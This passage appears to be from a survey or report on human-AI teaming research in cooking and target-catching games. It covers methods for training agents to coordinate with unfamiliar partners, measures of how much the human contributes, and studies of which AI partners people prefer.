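Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, removed the need for recordings with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. It has two stages. The designer first trains several agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they pick up different habits. The designer keeps the finished version of each agent and some versions from earlier in its training, which play less well. All of these go into a pool and stop learning. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from the pool, and maximises its average task score:

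(1/N) · Σᵢ J(AI, partnerᵢ)

N is the number of partners in the pool, and J is the expected task score with each one. If the pool contains cooks who keep left and cooks who keep right, an agent that always keeps left averages 5 points in the corridor, while one that first checks which side its partner keeps to can get 10.

The population in the 2019 study had limited variety. Its members trained with one another, and altered copies of the best regularly replaced the worst, so they could develop shared habits. Fictitious Co-Play instead trains its first agents separately.

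In tests by Strouse and colleagues, people strongly preferred playing with the new agent over all the alternatives. After adjusting published results to games of 400 time steps, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues put the agent's average score at 119 with people and 157 with a human model.

An agent trained with a varied pool of partners may learn one way of playing that works tolerably with everyone instead of adapting to each partner. Suppose that in Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter yields six soups with a partner who picks them up and none with a partner who doesn't, while carrying the onions around yields four with any partner. If a third of the pool never picks them up, passing averages at most four soups, so an agent that doesn't check what its partner is doing gains nothing by passing. This may be one reason population-trained agents so rarely accept a person's offer to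 cooperate.

In the version of Fictitious Co-Play that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built, a third of the partner pool consisted of untrained agents. On the Forced Coordination floor plan, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so games with these partners earn nothing and teach the agent very little. The researchers suspect this is why Fictitious Co-Play does worse there than training with a human model.

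### Partners with preferences of their own

All the finished agents in such a pool have the same goal, a high task score. This caused the spoiled tomato soup described earlier. The tomatoes were far from the pots, so every self-play agent in the pool had learned to make only onion soup, and the agent that trained with them had never had a partner that tried to make anything else.

Yu and colleagues dealt with this by giving the training partners hidden rewards of their own:

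R_hidden = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ

Each φ records whether a particular event has just happened, such as someone picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and each weight w is a random number. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes and a negative one on onions will cook tomato soup even if that earns the team fewer points. During its own training, the partner maximises this hidden reward while a temporary teammate maximises the task score.

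Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers kept only the partners that differed most in how often they caused each event. These made up half of a pool of 36, and the other half were trained on the task score. The final agent then trained with the whole pool, as in Fictitious Co-Play.

Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is a sensible choice under some hidden reward. In practice, their method covers only preferences about events the designer has listed, and the proof does not apply to people who adapt their play to the agent.

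Sixty volunteers, split into five groups, one for each floor plan, tested the agents. They first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then tried to score as high as possible. They clearly preferred the agent trained with hidden rewards. The table gives results for the floor plan with distant tomatoes. "Other pools" are two other methods that encourage variety among partners but still train all of them on the task score.

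| | Fictitious Co-Play | Other pools | Hidden rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a scripted partner that only adds tomatoes | 15.6 | 20.1 and 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Wrong additions to a person's tomato pot | 0.37 | 0.41 and 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Correct additions to a person's tomato pot | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.41 |
| Score when the person preferred onions | 343.7 | 325.1 and 334.7 | 340.3 |

The first row is from simulation, and the other three are averages from the games with people. The agent trained with hidden rewards was the only one that ever helped with a person's tomato soup, and it didn't score noticeably lower with people who preferred onions. It still made wrong additions, but about half as many as the others.

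On the onion-only floor plans, the same agent barely outperformed its rivals when tested with the 2019 human models. With real people, it scored significantly higher in Counter Circuit and passed more onions across the counter. Testing with human models alone would have missed most of this improvement.

### Generated partners and hidden strategies

A pool of 36 partners still leaves out many ways of playing. GAMMA, the method in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), fills some of the gaps with artificial partners that no one has trained individually. It trains two connected networks on recordings of an existing pool. An encoder compresses a stretch of play into a short list of numbers, and a decoder uses that list and the current state to reproduce the player's actions. The numbers are called latent variables because they describe a strategy that nobody has recorded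 directly. The designer can give the decoder new numbers to get a partner whose play falls somewhere between the strategies in the pool.

The researchers applied GAMMA to three kinds of pool, including one from Fictitious Co-Play. In each case it raised scores when playing with a human model, and it helped most on the two floor plans that allowed the most strategies. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues cite a score of 91 for the best version of GAMMA playing with real people in Counter Circuit.

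An agent trained with more varied partners still has to work out which kind it has now. In *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2021) had the agent compare the person with a library of known players. Their game has two roles: a bait lures a fortress into lowering its shield, and a shooter then destroys it. The researchers built nine baits and seven shooters and recorded how well every pair did. The best choice of shooter depended on the bait. One shooter destroyed 8.1 fortresses a minute with one bait but only 2.8 with another, while a second shooter destroyed 5.8 and 5.4 with the same two baits.

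During a game, the agent finds the player in its library whose policy best predicts the person's recent actions, then switches to the policy that did best with that player. With agents that never switched policies, people did better the more they resembled the agent's ideal partner (the correlation was 0.64 for baits and 0.83 for shooters). But in a pilot with people, the switching agent scored only slightly higher than the best fixed agents, and the difference was not statistically significant.

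*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, a method that combines recognition with generated partners. TALENTS trains an encoder and a decoder in much the same way as GAMMA, then groups the latent variables into clusters, each representing a type of strategy. In every training game, the agent receives its partner's cluster, so it can learn a suitable response to each type.

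With a real person, nobody can supply that label, so the agent keeps a weight for each cluster and updates it after every action:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(action | cluster)^η

It then keeps a share 1 − α of each weight and divides the remaining α equally among all the clusters. The number η sets how quickly the agent learns. When η is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and the sharing step has the same effect as assuming a small chance that the person will change plans.

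Suppose there are two clusters, cooks who fill pots and cooks who serve. After a person has filled pots for a long time, the agent's weight on "serves" might be one in a million. If the person then starts serving, and each action is four times as likely under "serves" as under "fills pots", the agent needs ten actions to favor "serves". With α at 0.05, the weight never falls below 0.025, and three actions are enough.

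In the study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds on one floor plan, with TALENTS, GAMMA and an ordinary population-trained agent. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either other agent, and people found it more fluent and trustworthy than the ordinary agent. In simulation, though, the ordinary agent did better than TALENTS on the Forced Coordination floor plan, where the jobs divide so clearly that there is little strategy to recognise.

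The researchers also slowed the agents to human speed, because people took only three or four actions a second in a game that allows ten. This removed much of the speed advantage that leads an AI partner to crowd a person out, so full-speed agents might behave quite differently with people.

### A shared list of sub-tasks

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues changed the agent instead of its training partners. People playing Overcooked tend to coordinate on sub-tasks such as fetching a dish, and much less on individual moves, so the researchers split their agent, HA², into two networks. A "manager" chooses a sub-task, such as taking an onion from the counter, from a fixed list, and a "worker" chooses the moves to carry it out.

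The worker trains separately, gaining 1 point for completing the assigned sub-task and losing 1 for doing something else, with small bonuses for efficient choices. The manager then learns which sub-tasks to choose, for the usual reward of 20 points per soup. This division makes private habits harder to form, because the worker's reward doesn't depend on how its teammate behaves and the manager can't control exactly where the agent stands.

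The two-part design works with any set of training partners, so the researchers tested it with two sets. Forty-seven people compared a pair of agents trained with a human model, and 24 compared a pair trained by Fictitious Co-Play. Only one agent in each pair had the design. That agent scored at least 18 per cent higher with people, who preferred it in 58 per cent of comparisons in the first group and 65 per cent in the second. They also rated it as easier to understand, which should make it easier to adapt to.

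When the researchers swapped two tiles on each floor plan and paired the agents with copies of themselves, the ordinary Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 8.7 points and the two-part version averaged 127.3. The ordinary agent had apparently learned routes through particular kitchens more than general cooking skills. The drawback of HA² is that someone has to write the list of sub-tasks, which is easy for onion soup but could be hard for less structured work.

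### When both sides adapt

The training pools described so far consist of partners that have stopped learning. People keep learning during a game, and when the agent adapts too, the two can fail to coordinate. Suppose a person makes tomato salad while the agent makes onion salad, and each then switches to what the other did last time. They will make different salads again in the next game, and could keep swapping indefinitely.

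Robot researchers had already studied this problem. In 2016, Nikolaidis and colleagues published a model of how people and robots adapt to each other. The robot described earlier, which could give way to a stubborn person and lead a flexible one, followed a year later.

Training two adaptive agents together gives each a partner that responds, but it also produces the private habits that worked with strangers only 19 per cent of the time. Biswas and colleagues avoid this by training agents in levels and freezing each level before training the next.

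At level 0, they write simple policies by hand. Each makes one particular salad and pays no attention to its partner.

A level-1 agent trains with a mixture of level-0 partners. It can't know at the start which salad its partner is making, so it learns to wait and then follow. With partners who could make every salad, it committed to a recipe after its partner did in 86 per cent of games.

At level 2, the final agent trains with level-1 partners. These partners wait for someone else to choose a recipe, so an agent that also waits makes no progress. The final agent learns to choose first, and did so in 80 per cent of games. When it did, its partner adopted its recipe 84 per cent of the time.

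When each partner could make only some of the salads, the level-2 agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it, in effect testing whether the partner could make a salad with it. A partner who could make that salad fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for one who couldn't. When the partner couldn't make it, the agent switched in 61 per cent of games to a recipe the partner could make. Only 21 per cent of the games in which it switched ended in success, but none of the others did.

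Biswas and colleagues prove that this procedure cannot create private signals if the handwritten policies contain none, each level stays frozen, and one policy can respond perfectly to every partner in the pool. The last condition may hold only roughly in practice, because an agent needs time to identify its partner.

The researchers also trained six agent designs in two ways, with level-0 partners only or in levels, and tested them with new level-1 partners. Training in levels raised the range of success rates from 35–63 per cent to 68–92 per cent. Their own design reached 82 per cent, but three of the others scored higher with the same training (83, 87 and 92 per cent), so the benefit comes mainly from the order of training. The test was favourable because the new partners had learned to adapt in the same way as those in training.

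The results also vary with the set-up. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) reported an earlier test with eight partners in which their method had a 90 per cent success rate and a rival method, LIAM, had a rate of zero. In the later tests, LIAM reached 50 per cent even without training in levels.

Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE, the strongest of the rivals trained in the usual way. The pairs delivered a salad in 80 per cent of games with NestRL and 52 per cent with PACE. People felt less time pressure with NestRL and rated it more adaptive. They did not play with the version of PACE that had trained in levels, which had reached 83 per cent in simulation. That comparison would have shown whether the order of training matters as much with people as it does in simulation.

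Success with NestRL rose over the five games of a round, while success with PACE stayed flat. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to the agent adapting to the person. But people may also have learned to follow an agent that made its choice early, and the delivery rate can't show whether the agent or the people changed.

This matters because whoever goes first chooses the salad. All three salads were worth the same, so the team lost nothing by following the agent, but a person who wanted a particular salad might have been less pleased. The researchers leave such private preferences to future work.

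### What the task score leaves unprotected

All of these methods train the final agent to maximise the task score, whether its partners are models of humans, old versions of other agents or generated strategies. Yu and colleagues give the partners hidden rewards, but the final agent's reward is still the team's points.

The agent learned to respect a preference for tomatoes because ignoring it ruined soups, but in the one-station kitchen it can ignore a person's wish to cook without ruining any. Suppose a designer fills the pool with partners who love cooking and would each like to make h soups. An agent that keeps the station for itself makes 12 soups with every partner, while one that gives way gets a team total of 12 − h. Adding more keen cooks doesn't change which policy scores higher, and may even teach the agent to recognise a keen cook and reach the station first.

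The designer could train the agent with the same pool but add the curved bonus for the person's soups to the score. This would reward the agent for leaving some of the cooking to the person, but the agent would learn how much to leave by training with simulated partners, whose wishes the designer has made up.

People's ratings can reveal some of what the score misses. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues noticed that agents trained with a human model generally scored lower than those trained by Fictitious Co-Play, yet people rated the human-model agents better on every question. The comparison is only suggestive because different people rated the two kinds of agent, but it gives designers a reason to keep some human play in training even when training with a pool of artificial partners produces higher scores.

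## Measuring how much the human contributed

Ratings show how a person felt about a partner, but an evaluator also needs to know what each of them did. The task score can't show this, because teams that divide the work differently can get the same score. In the one-station kitchen, 12 soups in a shift could come from a fast AI cook whose human teammate never touches the station, or from an expert human who makes a soup every 10 seconds while the AI stands idle.

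The person's contribution is the part of the result that came from their own actions or decisions. There are at least four ways to measure it, all easy to calculate for the kitchen. They give different results, and sometimes differ on whether the person contributed anything.

### Share of the work

The most obvious measure is the person's share of the work:

share = soups made by the person / soups made by the team

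With two stations, the person makes six of the 18 soups, or 33 per cent. When the cooks take strict turns at one station, the person makes four of the eight soups, or 50 per cent.

A person's share of the team's work is easy to calculate, but it depends on what is counted. In the make-work arrangement described earlier, the person only serves soup. They serve ten of the team's 11 soups (91 per cent), but their share of working time is 20 seconds out of 120 (17 per cent). In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas and colleagues list earlier studies that counted each cook's productive actions or the proportion of tasks each one completed, and those studies also had to choose what to count. The choice is harder still in a conversation with a language model, where both sides may rewrite the same sentence.

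The human's share of the work also rises when the AI does less. An expert cooking beside an idle AI has a share of 100 per cent, so a high share does not necessarily mean good teamwork.

### Marginal contribution

Marginal contribution compares the team with what the AI would have achieved by itself:

marginal contribution = team score − AI-alone score

With two stations, the team makes 18 soups and the AI alone would make 12, so the person adds 6. With strict turns at one station, the team makes only 8, so the person's contribution is measured as −4, even though they cooked 4 of the soups.

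The person's marginal contribution depends heavily on the AI. Suppose the AI cook at the single station becomes twice as fast but still takes turns with the person. The person now makes nearly five soups in a shift instead of four, because they spend less time waiting. But the AI alone would make 24, so the person's marginal contribution falls from −4 soups to about −14. With two stations, the person's marginal contribution stays at six soups.

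Marginal contributions also don't add up to the team's total. With strict turns, the AI's marginal contribution is 8 − 6 = 2 and the person's is minus 4, which sum to minus 2, though the team made eight soups. The standard remedy in game theory is the Shapley value, which averages what each player adds when joining first and when joining second. The person adds six soups as the first cook and minus 4 as the second, an average of one. The AI's average is seven. These averages sum to eight, but they credit the person with only one soup when the person made four.

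Marginal contribution is nearly useless as a measure when a task requires both parties. In Forced Coordination, the AI alone scores nothing, so if the pair earns 100 points, the person's marginal contribution is 100, whether they planned the whole operation or just passed onions over the counter.

### The complementarity ratio

The next measure replaces subtraction with division and adds a second baseline:

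complementarity ratio = team score / the higher of the human-only and AI-only scores

A ratio above 1 means that the mixed team did better than either alternative, which researchers call complementarity. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* treats this as the central aim of designing such teams. In the kitchen, two stations give a ratio of 18/12 = 1.5, and turn-taking at one station gives 8/12 = 0.67.

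Ratios above 1 seem uncommon in practice. In TechTarget's *Humans and AI*, Michelle Vaccaro, an MIT PhD student who co-wrote a comparison of people, AI systems and combinations of the two, calls this kind of synergy "surprisingly rare". In most of the cases her team examined, either people alone or AI alone did better than the combination.

Here too, the result depends on the baseline. The 1.5 compares a team of two with a single cook. Two AI cooks would make 24 soups at two stations, and compared with them, the mixed team's ratio drops to 0.75. At one station, a second AI cook adds nothing, so the ratio for turn-taking stays at 0.67. With this baseline, the kitchen where the person adds six soups scores only slightly higher than the one where they reduce the total by four. Someone deciding whether to give a lone worker an AI partner should compare the team with one cook, while an employer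 choosing between a person and a second machine should compare it with two AI cooks.

### Counting hand-offs

Two cooks who help each other all day can have the same totals as two who work separately in the same room. Biswas and colleagues therefore proposed constructive interdependence, a measure based on the individual steps.

They describe every action by the facts that must be true before it (its preconditions) and the facts it makes true (its effects). Planning researchers have used this notation, STRIPS, since 1971. Picking up an onion from the counter has the precondition "onion on counter", and putting one there has that fact as its effect. Two actions by different players are interdependent if:

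effects of the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's later action

The sign ⊆ means that every fact on the left also appears on the right. The giver's step has made the receiver's step possible.

The pair of actions must pass two more tests to count as constructive. First, the object involved must end up in the finished result, as an onion does when someone serves the soup it went into. Second, the giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. This prevents two cooks from raising the count by passing one onion back and forth.

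The measure also counts help that doesn't involve handing over an object. In Biswas and colleagues' example of a rescue in a burning house, a nurse treats a victim in 20 time steps, or 100 if the room is on fire. The measure counts a firefighter putting out the fire, because this makes the faster treatment possible.

The count can change depending on which facts the evaluator lists. Suppose the nurse hands a medical kit to a teammate to free her hands, then takes it back and uses it. The exchange was useful, but it wouldn't count because the kit ends up back with the nurse. Biswas and colleagues suggest recording in the kit's description that someone passed it on temporarily, so that the exchange counts. Two evaluators could reasonably describe the same rescue differently and get different numbers.

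In the two-station kitchen, each cook makes whole soups and hands nothing to the other, so constructive interdependence is zero. It is also zero when the cooks take turns. The table adds the other two arrangements at one station and uses a single cook as the baseline for the ratio.

| Arrangement | Team total | Person's share of soups | Marginal contribution | Complementarity ratio | Constructive interdependencies |
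|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stations, one each | 18 | 33% | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| One station, strict turns | 8 | 50% | −4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| One station, AI keeps it | 12 | 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One station, person only serves | 11 | 91% | −1 | 0.92 | 10 |

Marginal contribution and the ratio rank the four arrangements identically, but only because the AI alone is always the better baseline here. The person who only serves scores highest on both measures, though they have the dullest job of anyone who does any work. The kitchen where the person does nothing also scores higher on both than the one where they make half the soups.

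A count of hand-offs also leaves out help that consists of not doing something. If an AI partner sees a person heading for the last clean dish and leaves it for them, it has helped, but none of its actions made the person's action possible.

### Four agents in two kitchens

Biswas and colleagues used their measure to test four agents built to work with partners they had not trained with. One was trained using Fictitious Co-Play, and another trained with partners that had hidden rewards. The third, MEP, trained with a population whose members had received a bonus for varied behaviour. The fourth, COLE, bases its training on how badly different players coordinate. All four had trained to maximise the task score. They were tested in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where either can.

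In Counter Circuit, the researchers first gave each agent a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for it to cook. The agents from Fictitious Co-Play and hidden-reward training used none of them and scored nothing. COLE averaged 36 points but left 89 per cent of the openings unused, and MEP averaged 43 points but left 76 per cent unused.

The paper gives two figures for MEP's constructive interdependencies in this test, 0.83 per game in the table and 1.83 in the text. Two players following the passing strategy would have had 6.59 per game, so MEP reached either 13 or 28 per cent of what was possible, missing most of the available cooperation in either case. The higher figure looks more likely to be right, because MEP used 24 per cent of its openings, while COLE used 11 per cent and reached 14 per cent of what was possible.

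The agents also played with copies of themselves. In Counter Circuit, COLE and the agent trained with hidden rewards both averaged 120 points, but the COLE pair had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the other pair had 1.8. An evaluator who saw only the scores would miss this difference.

The researchers recruited 36 students for the games with people. Five took part in a pilot, so the main results come from the other 31, although the paper sometimes gives the number as 36. Each person played 16 rounds with AI partners. In the table, "unused" is the percentage of the person's openings that the agent did not use.

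| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive | Unused | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| Hidden rewards | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, a team's score correlated at 0.81 with its number of constructive interdependencies. In Counter Circuit the correlation was 0.19, so the score would explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in how much the two players built on each other's work. COLE's teams had about a sixth as many constructive interdependencies in Counter Circuit as in Forced Coordination, but scored higher.

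The high correlation in Forced Coordination is not very surprising, because every soup there needs three onions and a dish to cross the counter, which makes four hand-offs for 20 points. Dividing the average scores in the table by five gives 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1, almost exactly the numbers of constructive interdependencies. Where cooperation is required, the measure mostly reflects how many soups were delivered. Given this, it's odd that the correlation isn't closer to 1.

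The low correlation in Counter Circuit is more informative, but few hand-offs don't necessarily mean a bad partner, because cooks can do well by keeping out of each other's way. When the agents played there with a learned model of a person, COLE had the most constructive interdependencies (7.5) but tied for the lowest score (100). The agent trained with hidden rewards had 4.5 and scored 160.

The study also has no games between two people. A human teammate might have ignored a fair number of those onions too, and without that baseline it's hard to know how bad 70 per cent is. The gap between the two kitchens is stronger evidence against the agents.

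The results for Fictitious Co-Play show why an evaluator should also record who gave and who received. This agent left 98 per cent of people's openings unused in Counter Circuit, yet its teams averaged nearly one constructive interdependence per soup, the highest rate of the four. If people had been the givers every time, they would have had to create about 60 openings in each round. More probably, people were picking up things that the agent had put down, so the team's total includes help from a person who adapted to an agent that didn't adapt to them.

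Participants noticed less of this than one might expect. After each round, they rated on a five-point scale whether their partner had responded to their attempts to work with it. The average in Counter Circuit was 3.33, slightly but reliably above the neutral 3. They also rated whether the partner had tried to work with them, and that average was 3.31. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people's impressions are a poor guide to whether a team cooperated. People may also count a partner as responsive if it steps aside or works on a different soup, which the measure ignores.

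### Rewarding hand-offs in training

A measure that a program can compute from the record of play can also become part of the reward. Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the agents, leaving out COLE, with:

R_new = R_task + 0.3 × R_teaming

R_teaming rewards agents for constructive interdependencies. Over five million time steps, agents trained with this bonus formed more and more of these interdependencies, while agents trained on the task score alone showed little increase. The task scores of the two groups stayed about the same.

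Early in training, neither cook reliably picks up what the other puts down, so working alone brings more reward, and the agents settle on it before they have properly tried working together. Researchers call this a shadowed equilibrium. The small bonus for each successful hand-off gives the agents a reason to keep trying to cooperate.

The bonus is small, which may also explain why the scores didn't fall. If each constructive interdependence counts as one point, it adds 0.3 to the reward, while a soup is worth 20. An agent would need 67 extra hand-offs to make up for one lost soup. So the bonus can decide between two equally productive ways of working, as in Counter Circuit, but it is too small to make a fast cook give up the only station.

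With a much larger weight, the agent could earn the bonus unhelpfully, by putting every onion on the counter for the person to carry to a pot the agent was standing next to, because those onions do end up in a soup. The bonus is also the same whichever player passes to the other. The evidence from these preliminary experiments consists of training curves, so it doesn't show whether the retrained agents would pick up more of what a real person puts down.

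### The same agent at two speeds

The one-station kitchen suggests that a faster AI leaves the person less to do. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) reports a case where the opposite happened.

The researchers trained one agent by self-play and paired it with people in Overcooked-AI in two studies. In the first, the agent acted on every frame. In the second, the same agent had to wait between actions, for intervals they drew from games played by two people. After exclusions, 91 people played with the fast agent and 85 with the slowed one, for 20 episodes each. Pairs of AI agents and 62 pairs of people provided the baselines.

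The complementarity ratio was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slowed one. Both are below 1, and in both studies the mixed teams delivered fewer soups than either the human pairs or the AI pairs.

With the fast agent, people did more than the AI at all three steps the researchers tracked: filling pots, plating soup and delivering it. With the slowed agent, the two divided the job more clearly, with the AI concentrating on the onions and people doing more of the plating and delivery. To measure how evenly partners shared the work, Roessling and colleagues divided each team's reward by its members' individual contributions. This figure rose from 1.27 to 1.39. If the divisor is the larger of the two contributions, the busier partner's share fell from roughly 79 to 72 per cent.

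The likely reason is that the agent had never trained with a slower partner. It trained with copies of itself that made a decision on every frame, so a person who acts a few times a second would resemble a cook who mostly stands still. An agent that had learned conventions shared only with its copies might then wait for a move that the person would make much later or never. Roessling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest training across a range of speeds. Their result shows what happens when a fast agent can't adapt to a slow teammate. An agent that had learned to adapt might well take over most of the cooking, which is the usual fear.

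The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 also exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers slowed the AI pairs in the second study as well. This removed the AI pairs' lead over the human pairs and so lowered the ratio's denominator. In an invented example, human pairs make eight soups, fast AI pairs make 46 and the mixed team makes six, so the ratio is 6/46, or 0.13. If slower AI pairs also make eight, the ratio becomes 6/8, or 0.75, even though the mixed team still makes six. Roessling and colleagues write that matching the speeds did not improve the team's overall performance, so the change in who did what is the firmer finding.

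The study also excluded participants who did not complete the basic actions of placing onions, plating and delivering. This sensibly removes people who weren't trying, but it could also remove anyone the AI had shut out completely. An evaluator who wants to find sidelined people should keep such cases and examine them.

### Combining the measures

With several measures that disagree, it's tempting to combine them into one number. Take a weighted average of the team's total, as a fraction of the 12 soups the AI makes alone, and the person's share:

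index = w × (team total / 12) + (1 − w) × share

With one station, an AI cook that keeps it for itself gets an index of w, where w is the weight on the total. Taking strict turns gets 0.5 + 0.17w. The two are equal when w is 0.6, so the AI that shuts the person out ranks higher at a weight of 0.7, and the one that takes turns ranks higher at 0.5. The ranking of the two depends only on how many soups the evaluator thinks the person's involvement is worth. If the evaluator counts a soup as the person's whenever the person serves it, the arrangement in which the person only serves beats both at any weight below about 0.92.

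Multiplying the team's total by the person's share just gives the number of soups the person made. This index seems to avoid choosing a weight, since a zero on either part makes it zero, but it is highest when the person makes all six soups and the AI does nothing.

An evaluator could also add to a combined index how accurately each side predicts the other's moves, or how engaged the person feels. Both are worth knowing, but each addition requires choosing another weight, and a high value on one measure can hide a low value on another. A person might be engaged while working around a useless partner, and an AI that predicts someone perfectly can use those predictions to reach the station first. A combined index may be convenient for ranking many agents, as long as the separate figures appear beside it.

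### A test procedure

An evaluator with a trained partner and a few dozen volunteers could proceed as follows:

1. Decide why the person's contribution matters, and choose what to count accordingly. Working time may suit a concern about skills, while for authority over the goal it makes more sense to count decisions, such as which soup to cook.
2. Choose one floor plan that requires cooperation and another where it is optional. Most of the useful information will come from the second.
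3. Measure the baselines on the same floor plans, with the same time limit: the AI alone, the person alone, two people together and two AI agents together. Report which baseline goes into each ratio.
4. Run the mixed team with the AI at its normal speed and again at human speed. Compare the number of soups directly, since the AI-only baseline changes with the speed.
5. Record who did each step. Count constructive interdependencies separately for each giver, along with the openings that each side left unused, and compare these with the games between two people.
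6. Stop the game now and then to ask what the person is about to do. Without this, the record can't show whether the AI overrode them. Counts of steals, and of how unequal the players' scores are, can help here.
7. Replay the task with the person's character parked out of the way, then with the AI's parked instead. If the score barely changes in the first case, the team didn't need the person. If it barely changes in the second, the person was doing the work alone.

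## What people want from a partner, and what yielding costs the team

Even an exact measure of how much a person contributed doesn't show whether they minded contributing little. To study this, Mayer and colleagues had people play alongside two AI agents and then choose which one they preferred as a partner. The earlier examples of AI agents taking targets that people were already chasing come from this experiment.

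### The target game and its five agents

The person and the AI each steer an avatar to intercept targets, which move across the arena in straight lines, either slightly or much slower than the avatars. Each target is worth 0 to 15 points, and low-value targets are more common. The person clicks a target and the software works out the best route to it, so the game depends more on choosing targets well than on steering. Crosshairs show which target each player is chasing, and the screen also shows the person's score, the AI's score and the team's total.

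Mayer and colleagues ran the game with a maximum of either 5 or 15 targets in the arena. A new target appears only when an old one reaches the edge, or would have reached it if nobody had caught it. Catching targets faster doesn't bring new ones sooner, so each target the AI catches leaves one fewer for the person.

All five agents use the same planner, which compares every possible sequence of up to three targets. To keep the agents from switching back and forth, it changes plans only if the new one is at least 20 per cent better than the current one. The agents differ in the rule added to the planner.

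| Agent | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans as if it were playing alone |
| Omit | Leaves alone the target the person has clicked, and any others the person will hit on the way |
| Divide | Same as Omit, but also keeps to the half of the arena that the person is not in |
| Delay | Same as Omit, but pauses before each new target for about as long as the person has recently been taking |
| Bottom-Feeder | Same as Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets |

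The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the 287 who gave complete responses. Each received $5 for about 25 minutes, whatever they scored. Each person played with two of the five agents, completing one three-minute round with each agent at each target limit. The agents had colour names such as "Green-Bot", which changed between the two limits so that people would judge the agents afresh. After each pair of rounds, participants rated both agents and chose one.

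### Which agents people chose

These results are from the March 2025 version of the preprint. Each figure is the percentage of pairings in which people preferred that agent to the other one they had played with.

| Agent | At most 5 targets | At most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |

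The Ignorant agent lost to all four other agents at both limits. In written comments, people mostly discussed whether an agent had behaved like a teammate. One participant liked a bot because it "seemed to just let me get any of the targets that I wanted".

People did not always choose the agent that helped them score the most. They scored highest with the Delay agent when there were few targets, but chose it only half the time. When there were many targets, they scored highest with the Bottom-Feeder, but chose it less than half the time.

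The Bottom-Feeder fell from 67 to 44 per cent even though it followed the same rule throughout. When targets were scarce, it left the valuable ones to the person and picked up the rest, which was a sensible way to share the work. When targets were plentiful, it wasted its time on ones worth almost nothing, and people rated it the least competent of the five agents. People seem to like a partner that holds back only if it does something useful in the meantime.

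### A model of the choices

To find out what drove these choices, Mayer and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each agent a utility, U. The chance that someone prefers agent X to agent Y depends on the difference between the two utilities:

log [ P(choose X) / P(choose Y) ] = U_X − U_Y

If two agents have equal utility, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If one agent's utility is higher by 1, people choose it about 73 per cent of the time. With few targets, 82 per cent of people preferred Omit to Ignorant, which corresponds to a utility difference of about 1.5.

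The model treats each utility as a weighted sum of the agent's features, so it can predict choices from the differences between those features:

U_X − U_Y = β₀ + β₁(X₁ − Y₁) + β₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

X₁ and Y₁ are the two agents' values for the same feature, such as the number of steals, and β₁ is the weight that people place on it. β₀ captures any general tendency to favour whichever agent comes first. Score inequality is the absolute difference between the person's score and the AI's.

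The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor for each feature, which compares how well the data fit models with and without that feature. A value above 3 is moderate evidence that the feature matters, and a value above 10 is strong evidence.

| Feature | Weight, 5 targets | Bayes factor | Weight, 15 targets | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's score | 0.26 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| AI's score | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
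| Score inequality | −0.30 | 7.1 | −0.47 | 272 |
| Steals by the AI | −0.75 | 8,102 | −0.20 | 2.5 |
| Crossing paths | −0.05 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.6 |

People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and an agent that scored higher than them put them off more than one that scored lower. When targets were scarce, they also strongly preferred agents that stole less.

Mayer and colleagues conclude that neither player's score drove people's preferences. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a Bayes factor near 1 means the data can't settle the question. Evidence against an effect would need a value below about a third. The effects of the scores and of inequality are also hard to separate, because the model calculates inequality from the same two scores. If an AI that is already ahead takes a 10-point target the person would have caught, the person's score is 10 lower, the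 AI's is 10 higher and the gap is 20 wider. Better evidence that people didn't simply want points is that they scored highest with agents they did not especially like.

The researchers interpret the dislike of inequality as a wish to contribute meaningfully. That may be right, but people who just dislike having a lower score than their partner would make the same choices. A version of the game that showed only the team's total could help distinguish the two explanations.

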